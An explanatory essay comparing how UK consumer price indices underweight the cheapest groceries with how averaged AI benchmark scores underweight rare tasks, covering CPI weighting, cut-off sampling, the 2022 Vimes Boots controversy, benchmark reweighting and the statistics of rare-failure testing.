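# What average price indices miss about the cheapest goods, and what average AI benchmark scores miss about the rarest tasks

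## How a price index and an AI benchmark score are made

A consumer price index measures the average change in the prices households pay. Statisticians choose a basket of goods and services that represents what households buy, and track its cost from month to month. An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Its headline score is usually an average over the items.

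An accurate price index or benchmark score may still mislead people who depend on things it barely counts. A household that lives on the cheapest rice and pasta may face price rises that hardly move the national index. Someone who uses an AI model for a task that test designers seldom include may get much worse results than the model's score suggests. Both can happen even when the arithmetic is correct, because an average depends on what people include in it and how much weight they give each part.

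### Building the UK index

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) compiles the UK's Consumer Prices Index (CPI), the figure people usually quote as the country's inflation rate. The ONS sorts household spending into twelve divisions and then into finer categories. For example, the food and non-alcoholic drinks division includes food, which includes bread and cereals, which includes rice.

Each category is weighted by its share of total household spending. For most of 2026, ONS (2026) gave food and non-alcoholic drinks about 110 parts per thousand of the CPI, less than restaurants and hotels (139) or recreation and culture (152). ONS explains that most people spend far more on electricity than on baked beans, so a rise in the price of electricity has to move the index further than the same percentage rise in the price of baked beans.

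ONS staff cannot price everything households buy, so they pick representative items. ONS (2026) counted 760 in the 2026 basket, after adding 27 (including houmous and dashboard cameras) and removing 19. Staff use judgement to choose the items because there is no complete list of household purchases from which to draw a random sample. They consider how much people spend on an item, how much prices vary within its class, how easily a collector can find it and whether shops stock it all year.

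Food makes up a quarter of the items, far more than its share of spending. Coverage is thinner within each item, where the index relies heavily on assumptions about prices that aren't collected. For instance, collectors price tea bags in boxes of 80 and 240, and ONS assumes that the prices of other box sizes move in much the same way.

To combine the categories, ONS uses a Laspeyres-type index. A Laspeyres index is the cost of a fixed starting basket at new prices, divided by its cost at old prices:

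I = 100 × Σ(p₁ × q₀) / Σ(p₀ × q₀)

Here p₀ is an item's old price, p₁ its new price and q₀ the quantity in the starting basket, and Σ means "add up over all the items". Multiplying each item's price ratio, p₁/p₀, by its share of the starting spending and adding up the results gives the same answer. An invented household's monthly shopping shows how it works:

| Item | Quantity | Old price | New price | Old cost | New cost | Weight |
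|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 200 units | 30p | 30.6p | £60.00 | £61.20 | 60% |
| Beef | 4 kg | £9.00 | £9.27 | £36.00 | £37.08 | 36% |
| Cheapest pasta | 8 packets | 50p | 75p | £4.00 | £6.00 | 4% |
| Total | | | | £100.00 | £104.28 | 100% |

The index stands at 104.28, so prices have risen by 4.28%. Pasta went up by half and added two percentage points. A household that spent more of its money on pasta would have had a higher inflation rate. The real CPI takes its weights from the spending of all households together, so those that spend more count for more, a property that economists call plutocratic weighting. (Strictly, the CPI is a close relative of the Laspeyres index, a Lowe index, because the spending figures come from an earlier year and ONS revalues them at the starting prices.)

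### Which packet the collector prices

The weights settle how much rice counts. They do not settle which packet of rice, in which shop.

ONS sends collectors to 141 locations. Each region gets a number of locations in proportion to its share of national spending, and ONS picks them at random, giving busier shopping areas a higher chance of selection. It excludes places with too few outlets, although it may merge some of them with a neighbour. Collectors list up to 1,500 outlets in each location, and ONS draws its sample from that list. Where shops of one type differ widely in size, larger ones are more likely to be chosen, with floor space used as a proxy for turnover. For chains that set one price nationally, head-office staff gather the prices and weight them by the chain's market share. The local collection yields around 150,000 price quotes a month, each the price of one particular product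 in one shop at one time.

The collector has an item description such as "large loaf, white, unsliced", which several products may fit. For most items, the collector asks the retailer which brands are most popular and which of those the shop stocks regularly, then picks one product that represents what people in the area buy. The collector prices that same product every month and reviews the choice each January. Only prices open to any shopper count, which excludes loyalty-card prices and discounts for buying several.

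ONS does not know how much people spend on each of these individual products, so at this lowest level it averages their price changes without weights. The usual formula is the Jevons index, the geometric mean of the price ratios. If one of two packets doubles in price and the other stays the same, the Jevons index is the square root of 2 × 1, about 1.41, a rise of 41%. A 50p packet has as much influence as a £2 packet if a collector chose it, so for the cheapest products the collector's choice matters more than the averaging.

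According to the International Monetary Fund's chapter *Sampling*, a collector who takes the most sold product in a shop is practising cut-off sampling with a sample of one. Products that sell less have no chance of selection, so the result is biased if their prices move differently. The bias may be small if the omitted products carry little weight, or if their prices move like the rest. But a product with a tiny weight can double in price and barely change the index, even though people who buy it every week pay twice as much for it.

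Heravi and Morgan (2014), citing the International Labour Organization's 2004 manual, write in *Sampling Schemes for Price Index Construction* that combining loose item descriptions with a "most sold" rule systematically under-represents smaller brands and products that "important minorities" may buy.

They also tested cut-off sampling. They took barcode records of all the food that about 35,000 British households bought in 2004 and 2005, and treated the index for the whole set as the true one. Their cut-off scheme kept the two biggest categories by spending at each level of the classification, and the two biggest products at the bottom. They compared it with three schemes that drew products at random, giving bigger sellers better odds. They repeated each random draw 500 times. The cut-off scheme had a larger average bias than all three random schemes in seven of the thirteen food groups,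 and a smaller one than all three in two groups, fish and soft drinks.

I would be cautious about using this test as evidence about the CPI. The cut-off index was about 3 points too low for meat but 5 points too high for beer, so pricing best sellers does not necessarily understate inflation. The scheme was also stricter than ONS practice, in which different collectors choose different local favourites. And the rule excludes unpopular products, which may not be the cheap ones. A small brand may be expensive, and in some shops the best seller will be the cheapest packet on the shelf.

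Since the February 2026 index, the rule has also applied to less of the grocery market, because ONS now collects till records of the full range of products sold in about half of that market.

### What the index is for

The government uses the CPI to set the Bank of England's inflation target, and ONS also values it for international comparisons. ONS says price indices can also affect tax allowances, wages, state benefits and pensions, among other things.

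These uses can call for different averages. A central bank steers the whole economy, so it has good reason to want a figure that counts each pound of spending equally. Someone deciding how much to raise a pension has a particular group in mind. The IMF's *An Introduction to CPI Methodology* allows an index for pensions to take its weights from pensioner households and to leave out luxury brands that hardly matter to poorer households.

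ONS describes its consumer price statistics as measures of average inflation and notes that "no two households spend their money in the same way". The weights reflect overall spending and, ONS says, "not any one specific household". A family's costs can therefore rise faster than the CPI without any error in the index. The mistake, if there is one, is using this average for a purpose that needs a different average.

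### From test items to a composite score

The makers of a benchmark write or collect a set of items and fix a way to mark them, such as a reference answer or a program that checks the result. They run a model on every item, mark its attempts and take the average. A common rule is pass@1, under which only the first attempt at an item counts. Where testers run the whole set several times to reduce the effect of luck, they average over all the runs:

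score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Each p is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and k is the total number of attempts. Items usually count equally, so the weight of each type of task is its share of the items. If 20 questions in a set of 1,000 concern tax law, tax law has a weight of 2%, even for a user who asks only about tax law.

Testers often run several benchmarks together as an evaluation suite and combine the results into an index. One current example comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out, combines nine benchmarks in four categories, each worth 25%:

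| Category | Benchmark | Tasks | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Parts of multi-week office projects | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
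| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific work at the command line | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual recall (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Reasoning and knowledge questions | 1,000 | 10% |

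Some components use measures other than the percentage of right answers. In AutomationBench-AA, a model's score on a task is the share of objectives it completes, or zero if it breaks any of the task's guardrails. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, based partly on comparisons between pairs of models' work. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5.

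Items that have equal weight within a benchmark can have different weights in the index. The 40 physics problems in CritPt make up 10% of the index, and the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond make up another 10%, so one physics problem counts 25 times as much as one HLE-Diamond question.

The total can also sit a long way from its parts. Sebastian Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, gives the figures for one model, Mistral Large 4: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, which come to a total of 26.0. A scientist who went by the total would expect twice the score that the model gets in science. (The categories differ in difficulty, so the gap between 40.6 and 13.0 is only a rough guide to the model's relative strengths.)

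CPI weights record what households spend. The four equal quarters of the Intelligence Index look more like a design choice than a measurement of what people use models for. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes a closer parallel to spending weights. It covers separate indexes for fields such as law, finance and medicine, each of which weights capabilities by how often they appear in real tasks in the field. AutomationBench-AA counts for 5% of the legal index and 35% of the one for business strategy and operations, so the same model can rank differently depending on the field. Still, changing the weights of existing tests cannot add a kind of task that none of them contains.

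Some composite scores come from a statistical model instead of a simple average. Epoch AI, a research group, fits such a model to results from many benchmarks, infers how hard each benchmark is, and gives more weight to those that are most informative about general capability. It warns that a highly specialised AI model may score low despite being very capable in its own domain.

Like the CPI basket, these suites change over time. Artificial Analysis (2026) described its August revision as one of its regular updates to the tests and methods.

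### Cheap goods and rare tasks

The lowest-cost tail and the low-frequency tail both count for little in an average, but for different reasons. The lowest-cost tail consists of the cheapest versions of each good, which people may buy often but which take a small share of national spending. The low-frequency tail consists of tasks or situations that seldom arise in a model's use or in its tests.

The invented household above bought eight packets of pasta and four kilos of beef, yet pasta had only a ninth of beef's weight in the index. Spending is price times quantity, so a low price reduces a product's weight however often people buy it. Households rarely buy a sofa, but its high price still gives it weight. Test items have no prices. A type of task has little weight in an AI score because the benchmark contains few examples of it, or because the designers of an index of several benchmarks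 gave that benchmark a low weight.

Cheap goods are not rare purchases, so evidence about the price of value pasta is not by itself evidence about rare tasks. The comparison is closest for tasks that some people do every day but test suites hardly include. Work in languages other than English may be an example. The Intelligence Index is primarily in English, and Artificial Analysis reports its multilingual results separately, so someone who works with a model in Swahili all day depends on an ability that the main score barely reflects. The comparison is much looser for situations that almost nobody meets, where a failure matters mainly if it does serious harm.

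Thin coverage is also harmless unless the neglected part behaves differently from the rest. If the cheapest products rise in price no faster than more expensive ones, and models handle rare tasks as well as common ones, both averages will work well even for people who buy the cheapest products or need help with the rarest tasks.

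## The arithmetic of what an average leaves out

The cheapest goods and the rarest tasks can have little or no effect on an average for three reasons. They may be included with a small weight, they may be eligible but missing from the sample by chance, or the rules may exclude them. Reweighting fixes only the first problem, because in the other two cases there are no data to reweight.

| What happens | In a price index | In an AI test | Remedy |
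|---|---|---|---|
| Small weight | Value pasta has its own price series but takes little spending | 20 of 1,000 items concern tax law | New weights |
| Missed by the sample | The collector prices the best-selling pasta, not the value packet | A random draw of requests contains none about tax law | A larger or better aimed sample |
| Outside the test | The CPI leaves out loyalty-card prices | An English-only test has no requests in Swahili | A wider test |

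### When a small weight matters

Suppose the cheapest line of groceries accounts for 5% of national spending and rises in price by 50%, while everything else rises by 5%. The average rise is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 5% = 7.25%. A household that spends 60% of its money on the cheapest line faces a rise of 0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 5% = 32%. A price collector who records only the best-selling product, which in this example is outside the cheapest line, reports a rise of 5%.

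Both 7.25% and 32% are correct, one for national spending and the other for the household. The collector's 5% is wrong for both.

The gap between a group's average and the overall average follows from an identity:

G − A = Σ (gᵢ − wᵢ) × xᵢ

The gap between a group's average price rise, G, and the overall average, A, is G − A = Σ(gᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ, where xᵢ is the price rise of item i, gᵢ is its weight for the group and wᵢ is its weight overall. In the example, the gap is (0.60 − 0.05) × 50 + (0.40 − 0.95) × 5 = 27.5 − 2.75 = 24.75 percentage points, the difference between the group's 32% and the overall 7.25%.

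Each set of weights adds up to 1, so a household that spends more of its budget on one item must spend less of it on others. If all prices rise at the same rate, these differences cancel and there is no gap. There is also no gap if everyone buys the same mix, however unevenly prices rise.

The gap between a group's inflation rate and the national rate can be zero even when the group's spending weights differ from the average and prices rise at different rates. Suppose a household spends an extra 10% of its budget on value pasta and an extra 10% on value rice. If pasta prices rise 10 points faster than average, rice prices rise 10 points slower, and prices of the goods it buys less of rise at the average rate, the effects of pasta and rice cancel out. The gap is large only if the group spends more on the items whose prices rise fastest.

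*At What Price?* (US National Research Council, 2002) lists the same conditions for groups to have different inflation rates. The groups must buy different things, relative prices must change, and the changes must affect one group's purchases more than another's. The council thought that the first two conditions hold most of the time, but found little evidence about the third.

The identity also applies to success rates. Suppose rare requests make up 2% of a model's use, and it succeeds on 40% of them and 95% of the rest. Its average success rate is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 95% = 93.9%. For a user whose requests are half rare, the average is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 95% = 67.5%. The gap is the difference in the weight on rare requests times the difference in success rates, or 0.48 × −55 = −26.4 points.

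A developer who watches only the average has little reason to work on the rare requests. Raising their success rate from 40% to 95% would add 1.1 points to the average, and letting it fall to zero would lower the average by 0.8. A list of failures would make the problem easier to see, since rare requests account for about a fifth of them (1.2 of the 6.1 points by which the model falls short of 100%).

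### Counting pounds and counting households

In the 7.25% average, every pound of spending counts equally. *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* (Diewert and Shimizu, 2025) describes a way to picture this that the economist Henri Theil proposed in 1967. He imagined drawing a dollar of spending at random and recording how much the price of the item it bought had changed. Every dollar is equally likely to be drawn, so an item's chance of selection is its share of spending. Theil averaged the logarithms of the price ratios, but averaging the ratios themselves, weighted by starting-period spending, gives the Laspeyres index.

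To count households equally instead, first draw a household at random and then a pound of its spending. The difference is easy to see in an economy of two households, with the same prices as before:

| Household | Monthly spending | Spent on the cheapest line | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | £100 | £60 (60%) | 32% |
| Richer | £1,100 | £0 (0%) | 5% |
| Both together | £1,200 | £60 (5%) | 7.25% |

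Plutocratic weighting gives (100 × 32% + 1,100 × 5%) / 1,200 = 7.25%, because the richer household counts eleven times as much as the poorer one. Democratic weighting counts them equally and gives (32% + 5%) / 2 = 18.5%. That average is still 13.5 points too low for the poorer household and 13.5 points too high for the richer one.

*Whose Inflation?* (Ley, 2005) explains that the economist S. J. Prais showed in the late 1950s that a standard CPI is an average of every household's own price index, weighted by the household's total spending. It also reports that the economist John Muellbauer, in work published in 1974, looked for the household whose budget best matched the weights of the UK index and found it at the 71st percentile of household spending.

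That doesn't make the plutocratic index a mistake. *Alternative Price Indices* (2000), an article in the US *Monthly Labor Review*, treats the two kinds of index as equally valid in economic theory.

Ley splits the plutocratic index minus the democratic one into two parts:

gap = ζ × Σ βᵢ × xᵢ

The first part, ζ, measures inequality in household spending (the variance of spending divided by the square of its mean). The second part depends on βᵢ, the change in item i's budget share when a household's spending rises by an amount equal to the mean. For the two households, ζ is 0.694, and β is −0.36 for the cheapest line and +0.36 for everything else. The gap is 0.694 × (−0.36 × 50 + 0.36 × 5) = −11.25 points, which is 7.25% minus 18.5%.

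Inequality makes the gap larger or smaller, but price movements decide its direction. When the things that poorer households favour rise fastest, the plutocratic index is the lower of the two. When luxuries rise fastest, it is the higher. For Spain, Ley used one household survey for every year from 1993 to 1997, so only prices could change the gap:

| Year | Plutocratic inflation | Democratic inflation | Gap (points) |
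|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 5.271% | 5.165% | +0.105 |
| 1994 | 4.621% | 4.701% | −0.080 |
| 1995 | 4.079% | 4.130% | −0.050 |
| 1996 | 3.180% | 3.090% | +0.090 |
| 1997 | 2.494% | 2.369% | +0.125 |

These gaps are much smaller than the hypothetical 11-point gap, and they changed sign twice in five years. A small gap in one period is therefore weak evidence about the gap in another, because different prices may be rising.

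Ley gives two reasons to think that estimates like these, which rely on broad categories, are too small. First, each category's price index already gives more weight to people who spend more. Second, spending patterns look more alike in broad categories than in narrow ones. For example, a rich family and a poor one may spend similar shares of their budgets on bread but buy quite different loaves.

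### What new weights can repair

New weights can correct an AI score if the test already contains the rare task. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, set out a method that weights each item by a ratio:

item weight = share of its type in deployment / share of its type in the benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 20 of them rare, but half of a user's requests are rare. To reflect that user's mix of requests, each rare item gets a weight of 50/2 = 25, and each common item gets 50/98, or about 0.51. A model that gets 8 of the 20 rare items and 931 of the 980 common ones right has a reweighted score of (25 × 8 + 0.51 × 931) / 1,000, or 67.5%.

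The method works only if every type of task in deployment also appears in the benchmark, because the ratio for a missing type would require dividing by zero. It also assumes that the model does as well on each type in deployment as it did in the benchmark, so it doesn't work if the benchmark has 20 easy questions about tax law and a tax lawyer asks the model hard ones.

Reweighting also makes the score less precise. One lucky answer to a rare item now adds 2.5 points, up from 0.1. With only 20 rare items, the 67.5% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Zhang and colleagues reduce this kind of error by combining a few reliable marks with signals that are easier to collect, such as another model's opinion of each answer. However, their experiments test the method on scores for separate types of item, not on the reweighted total.

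*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) also recommends weighting tasks by how often they come up in deployment, along with a measure of unevenness such as the 10th-percentile task score. A low percentile is useful when nobody knows the mix of requests in deployment, but it covers only tasks in the test.

Price statisticians run into the same limit within categories. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has produced indices for groups such as pensioners by reweighting its category indices. As the National Research Council pointed out, every group then gets the same price series within each category. A suit from Brooks Brothers and one from Walmart both go into "men's suits". Reweighting can make suits count for less in a poor household's index, but it cannot show whether Walmart's suit prices rose faster than Brooks Brothers'.

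More detailed price records alone would not fully solve the problem. The bureau gets prices from shops and spending patterns from households, so it cannot link a price to the person who paid it. The council suggested research into household scanners, which would record what each household bought and the price it paid.

### When the sample contains no rare cases

Suppose a type of request occurs once in 1,000, and testers draw 200 requests at random from real use. The chance that the sample contains no requests of that type is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The chance that it contains exactly one is about 16%, and a single pass or fail is little evidence of how well the model handles that type of request.

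A larger random sample will eventually include the missing type, but if the rule is to record the best-selling product in each shop, visiting more shops may never add the value packet.

A similar calculation gives the number of trials needed to rule out a failure rate. If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out p with 95% confidence, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

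(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the exact answer is 2,995 trials without a failure. Conversely, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would get through 2,995 trials without a failure just under 5% of the time. The chance that a model that passes all 2,995 trials fails less often than once in 1,000 requests also depends on what the testers knew beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%.

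The rule is familiar in medicine. If none of the 1,500 patients in a drug trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its frequency is 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this as a regulatory requirement, and warns that a drug may still cause a side effect that didn't appear in the trial. A lower standard of confidence requires fewer observations. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many records meet a condition, uses a 10% chance instead of 5%. The limit is then 2.3/n, so 2,302 observations without the event are enough for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

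Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. The table gives some of Kaur's figures for the chance that a model with a given rate of harmful answers passes with no failures:

| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
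| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The 520 trials match the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If all of them are clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 174. Such tests can still rule out more frequent failures. For a failure rate of 1 in 100, 299 clean trials meet the 95% standard, and seven of the eight test sets that Kaur examined are at least that large.

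Real tests often give less information than their size suggests because many of their prompts come from a few templates. A model that handles one prompt will probably handle its near-copies. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts give about as much information as 880 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation.

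*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that its first analysis was misleading because of a small sample. The experiment used tools that failed at random at set rates. At each of the three lowest rates, from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000, there were 30 groups of 50 trials, and none of the 90 groups contained a failure. By chance alone, about 28.5 of the 30 groups would have no failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 29.9 at 1 in 10,000. The paper calls this an "empty-tail artifact" and recommends checking how many failures occurred at each rate before interpreting the overall curve.

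Even 3,000 trials without a failure may do little to reassure someone who depends on a rare task. They limit the failure rate across all requests to about 1 in 1,000, but a model could stay within that limit and still fail every time on a type of request slightly rarer than that. Testing the rare type directly takes far fewer trials, since 200 independent trials of that type without a failure would put its failure rate below about 1.5%.

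Testers can do that only if they know the type exists and include it. Suppose a model fails on every request in Welsh, and a test contains no Welsh. The test will find none of these failures in 200 trials or in 2 million, but the model will fail on every request from someone who writes only in Welsh. Kaur makes the general point that, without an assumption linking the test to deployment, a test that finds no failures puts no limit on failures in deployment.

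### A benchmark as a spread of difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, applied similar reasoning to easy and hard questions. They place each item in a benchmark on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). If s(z) is a model's success rate at difficulty z, its score on n items is:

S = (1/n) × Σ s(zᵢ)

In a benchmark of n items, each item adds a weight of 1/n at its point on the difficulty scale. So every benchmark weights levels of difficulty, even if its makers never chose the weights. Mathematicians call this set of weights an empirical measure.

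One problem that Sun and colleagues identify is measure mismatch, where these weights differ from the mix that matters to the user. It can reverse a ranking, as in this invented case:

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Benchmark, 90% easy | User, 50% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| B | 98% | 40% | 92.2% | 69.0% |

Model B wins on the benchmark, but model A is much better for the user.

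They measure the mismatch as the average distance the items would have to move along the scale to match a target mix. This is the Wasserstein distance, which they call Difficulty Distribution Mismatch (DDM). If nobody has specified a target, they use an even spread, arguing that when nobody knows where on the scale two models differ, any other target could shrink or exaggerate the difference. They don't claim that an even spread suits every purpose.

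Suppose a benchmark has four items with difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. If the items were evenly spread, their difficulties would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The actual difficulties differ from these by 0.125, 0.275, 0.425 and 0.125. The DDM is the average of these differences, about 0.24.

The DDM limits how far a benchmark can misstate one model's lead over another. If the difference between the two models' success rates changes by at most L per unit of the scale, their lead on the benchmark and their lead on the target mix differ by at most L × DDM. MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, has a DDM of 0.164. If L is 0.5, the two leads differ by at most 8.2 percentage points, so a model that leads by more than that on an even spread must also lead on MATH-500.

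The other problem is a coverage gap, a stretch of the scale with no items. The four-item benchmark has nothing between 0.2 and 1, so its largest gap is 0.8. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement confined to a stretch no wider than the largest gap can go undetected, however many times testers rerun the benchmark. An improvement over a wider stretch must include at least one item, so testers will detect it with enough reruns.

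They then measured 25 popular benchmarks. For most, they ran 12 models of widely varying ability and estimated each item's difficulty based on which models solved it. They used published results for the four that test AI agents. Ten of the 25 had a DDM of at least 0.10, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10.

Larger benchmarks tend to have smaller gaps, but not necessarily a better mix. AMC23, with 40 maths problems, had the widest gap (0.217) and a DDM of 0.089. ScienceQA, with 4,241 questions, had a gap of only 0.045 but the highest DDM, 0.178. HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, was poor on both measures, with a gap of 0.165 and a DDM of 0.148.

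One of the two remedies they tried was to remove items from the crowded parts of the scale on eight maths benchmarks. They then compared each benchmark's ranking of models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, compared with 0.895 when they removed the same number of items at random. But more than half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, and three benchmarks showed no gain.

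Their other remedy, BenchFill, adds items by having a language model rewrite existing questions until one lands near the middle of a gap. Human experts then check it. Across eight benchmarks, three new items cut the combined width of the three largest gaps by an average of 33%, close to the 35% that perfectly placed items would achieve.

The results on gaps look less worrying in practice than in theory. The proof is about a model that improves inside a gap and nowhere else. But Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty with a formula in which success falls smoothly as questions get harder, so a model that improves inside a gap should also do somewhat better on the items on either side. The scale runs from a benchmark's easiest item to its hardest, so it cannot show whether every question is too easy.

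A task can also be rare without being difficult. A benchmark could cover every level of difficulty evenly and still contain nothing in Swahili, even though a model may fail at simple requests in that language. BenchFill would be unlikely to help, because it makes new questions by rewriting existing ones.

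## Shelf prices of the cheapest groceries, 2021 to 2022

In 2022, after a list of supermarket prices spread widely on Twitter, the ONS measured for the first time whether the cheapest groceries rise in price faster than the rest.

In January 2022 the ONS announced that consumer prices had risen by 5.4% in the year to December, the fastest rate in nearly 30 years. Jack Monroe, a food writer and anti-poverty campaigner, responded with prices from a local branch of one of the four biggest supermarkets. The cheapest pasta there had gone from 29p to 70p for 500g in a year, a rise of 141%. *Viral Twitter thread says inflation figures 'ignore the reality'* (Javed, 2022) lists more of Monroe's examples, including canned spaghetti (13p to 35p) and bread (45p to 58p). Mushrooms had gone from 59p for 400g to 57p for 250g, about 55% more per gram. Grocery Gazette quotes the steepest rise, for the cheapest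 rice, which had gone from 45p for a kilo to £1 for half a kilo, 344% more per gram.

Monroe also complained that cheap products were disappearing. The shop's value range had shrunk from more than 400 products to 91, while the price of its upmarket ready meals had stayed at £7.50 for ten years. Monroe concluded that the official figure "grossly underestimates the real cost of inflation" for the poorest people.

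The list came from one shop and Monroe chose the items, so it couldn't show how the prices of cheap groceries were changing in general. The CPI couldn't show that either, because it has no separate index for the cheapest version of each product.

### The Vimes Boots Index and the ONS reply

Monroe planned to fill the gap with the Vimes Boots Index, a new index of the cheapest staples compiled with volunteers who included economists and former ONS staff. The name comes from Terry Pratchett's fantasy novel *Men at Arms* (Meyer, 2022, *High inflation is battering consumers around the globe*). In the novel, a policeman named Sam Vimes can only afford ten-dollar boots that soon leak, while a richer man buys fifty-dollar boots that last ten years. Over those ten years, Vimes spends a hundred dollars on boots and still has wet feet.

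The boots story is about the cost of being poor at any one time, not about inflation. Cheap boots would be just as bad a deal even if all prices stayed the same. Monroe's index was meant to record rising prices and disappearing budget lines, which is closer to what a price index normally does.

Monroe hoped to publish the index in mid-February 2022. According to L-Space Wiki's *Vimes Boots Index*, a page on a Pratchett fan site, the index has never come out, and later work by the ONS largely removed the need for it.

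A week after the thread, the ONS's head of inflation statistics, Mike Hardie, replied in a blog post that Meyer quotes. He wrote that the average rate "can conceal a lot". Fruit drinks and low-fat spread had gone up by more than 30% on average, and it was not uncommon for a single price quote to more than double. Hardie added that isolated jumps like these have little effect on the headline rate.

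The ONS also resumed publishing inflation figures by household income, which it had suspended during the pandemic. The Independent's *We won’t solve the cost-of-living crisis if we can’t measure it* reports that these figures showed inflation of 5.3% for low-income households and 5.5% for high-income ones. This did not address Monroe's criticism, because figures of this kind, like the US indices for pensioners, use the same price series for pasta whichever packet a household buys.

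The economist Julian Jessop thought that campaigners were claiming too much credit. Jessop, in *The ONS’s inflation measurement change isn’t ‘new’*, pointed out that ONS had already planned to replace many collected prices with supermarket till records. That is correct: ONS's *Made to measure* (2021), published two months before the thread, gave 2023 as the starting date. (The final go-ahead came only in January 2026, as Hardie (2026), in *Supermarket scanner data bring step change in measurement of inflation*, announced.)

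Jessop also guessed that the existing method overstated inflation, because shoppers switch to cheaper alternatives when a price goes up. That may be true of shoppers on average, but someone who already buys the cheapest rice has no cheaper rice to switch to.

### The Grocer checks the list

The Grocer (2022), a trade magazine, tested Monroe's claims with supermarket prices from the data firm Assosia. At Asda, the cheapest products on the list cost 56% more than a year earlier. At Tesco and Sainsbury's, which were matching some of Aldi's prices, the cheapest products had gone up roughly in line with average inflation. The increases at Morrisons were closer to Asda's.

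The table compares Monroe's figures with The Grocer's for Asda and with ONS figures published in May 2022. The ONS figures cover a slightly later year and are averages for the cheapest product at seven supermarkets.

| Cheapest version of | Monroe, one shop, to January 2022 | The Grocer, Asda, to January 2022 | ONS, seven supermarkets, to April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | +344% | +162% | +15% |
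| Pasta | +141% | +67% | +50% |
| Baked beans | +45% | +10% | +7% |
| Bread | +29% | – | +16% |
| Apples | +51% | – | −1% |
| Curry sauce | +197% | +39% | – |

Monroe was right that some of the cheapest foods had risen far faster than 5.4%, and pasta stands out in all three columns. But the rises are smaller when more shops are included, which suggests that price rises at Monroe's shop were unusually steep.

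Much of the rise at Asda came from products it had dropped. At the start of 2021, Asda sold a kilo of rice from its Smart Price value range for 45p. It dropped the rice from its website that September, and the cheapest kilo there now cost £1.18. Over two years, Asda removed almost half of its 224 Smart Price products from its website, but only 9% of its premium range. Morrisons had also stopped selling its 80p bags of misshapen apples, leaving shoppers to pay at least £1.20.

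Asda objected that The Grocer had made inaccurate comparisons and had left out Smart Price products that were still on sale in its stores. Leaving them out would overstate the rise for shoppers who could still find the 45p bag in a store. Monroe replied that many disabled and older people shop online because they cannot get to a store.

The prices of cheap products did not always rise faster. At Asda, a tin of Heinz beans went from 85p to £1, up 18%, while the budget tin went from 29p to 32p, up 10%. At Tesco, budget fusilli rose from 53p to 70p, while Napolina's stayed at £1. According to The Grocer, one reason for rises like that is that value products have thinner profit margins, which leave less room to absorb higher costs.

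On 7 February Asda (2022) announced that it would stock all 200 products in its value ranges in all 581 of its food stores by 1 March. Only 300 stores had carried the ranges before, with 150 products. Asda had also added 100 value products to its website that week.

### How ONS tracked the cheapest products

ONS then ran its own study, *Tracking the price of the lowest-cost grocery items, UK, experimental analysis* (2022), and published it in two releases, in May and October.

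ONS staff used a government survey of household food purchases to find the items that the poorest tenth of households (after adjusting for household size) spent the most on and bought in the largest quantities. They also wanted a broad range of foods, and let some items represent similar ones, such as minced beef for other beef. They chose 30 items, from apples to vegetable oil.

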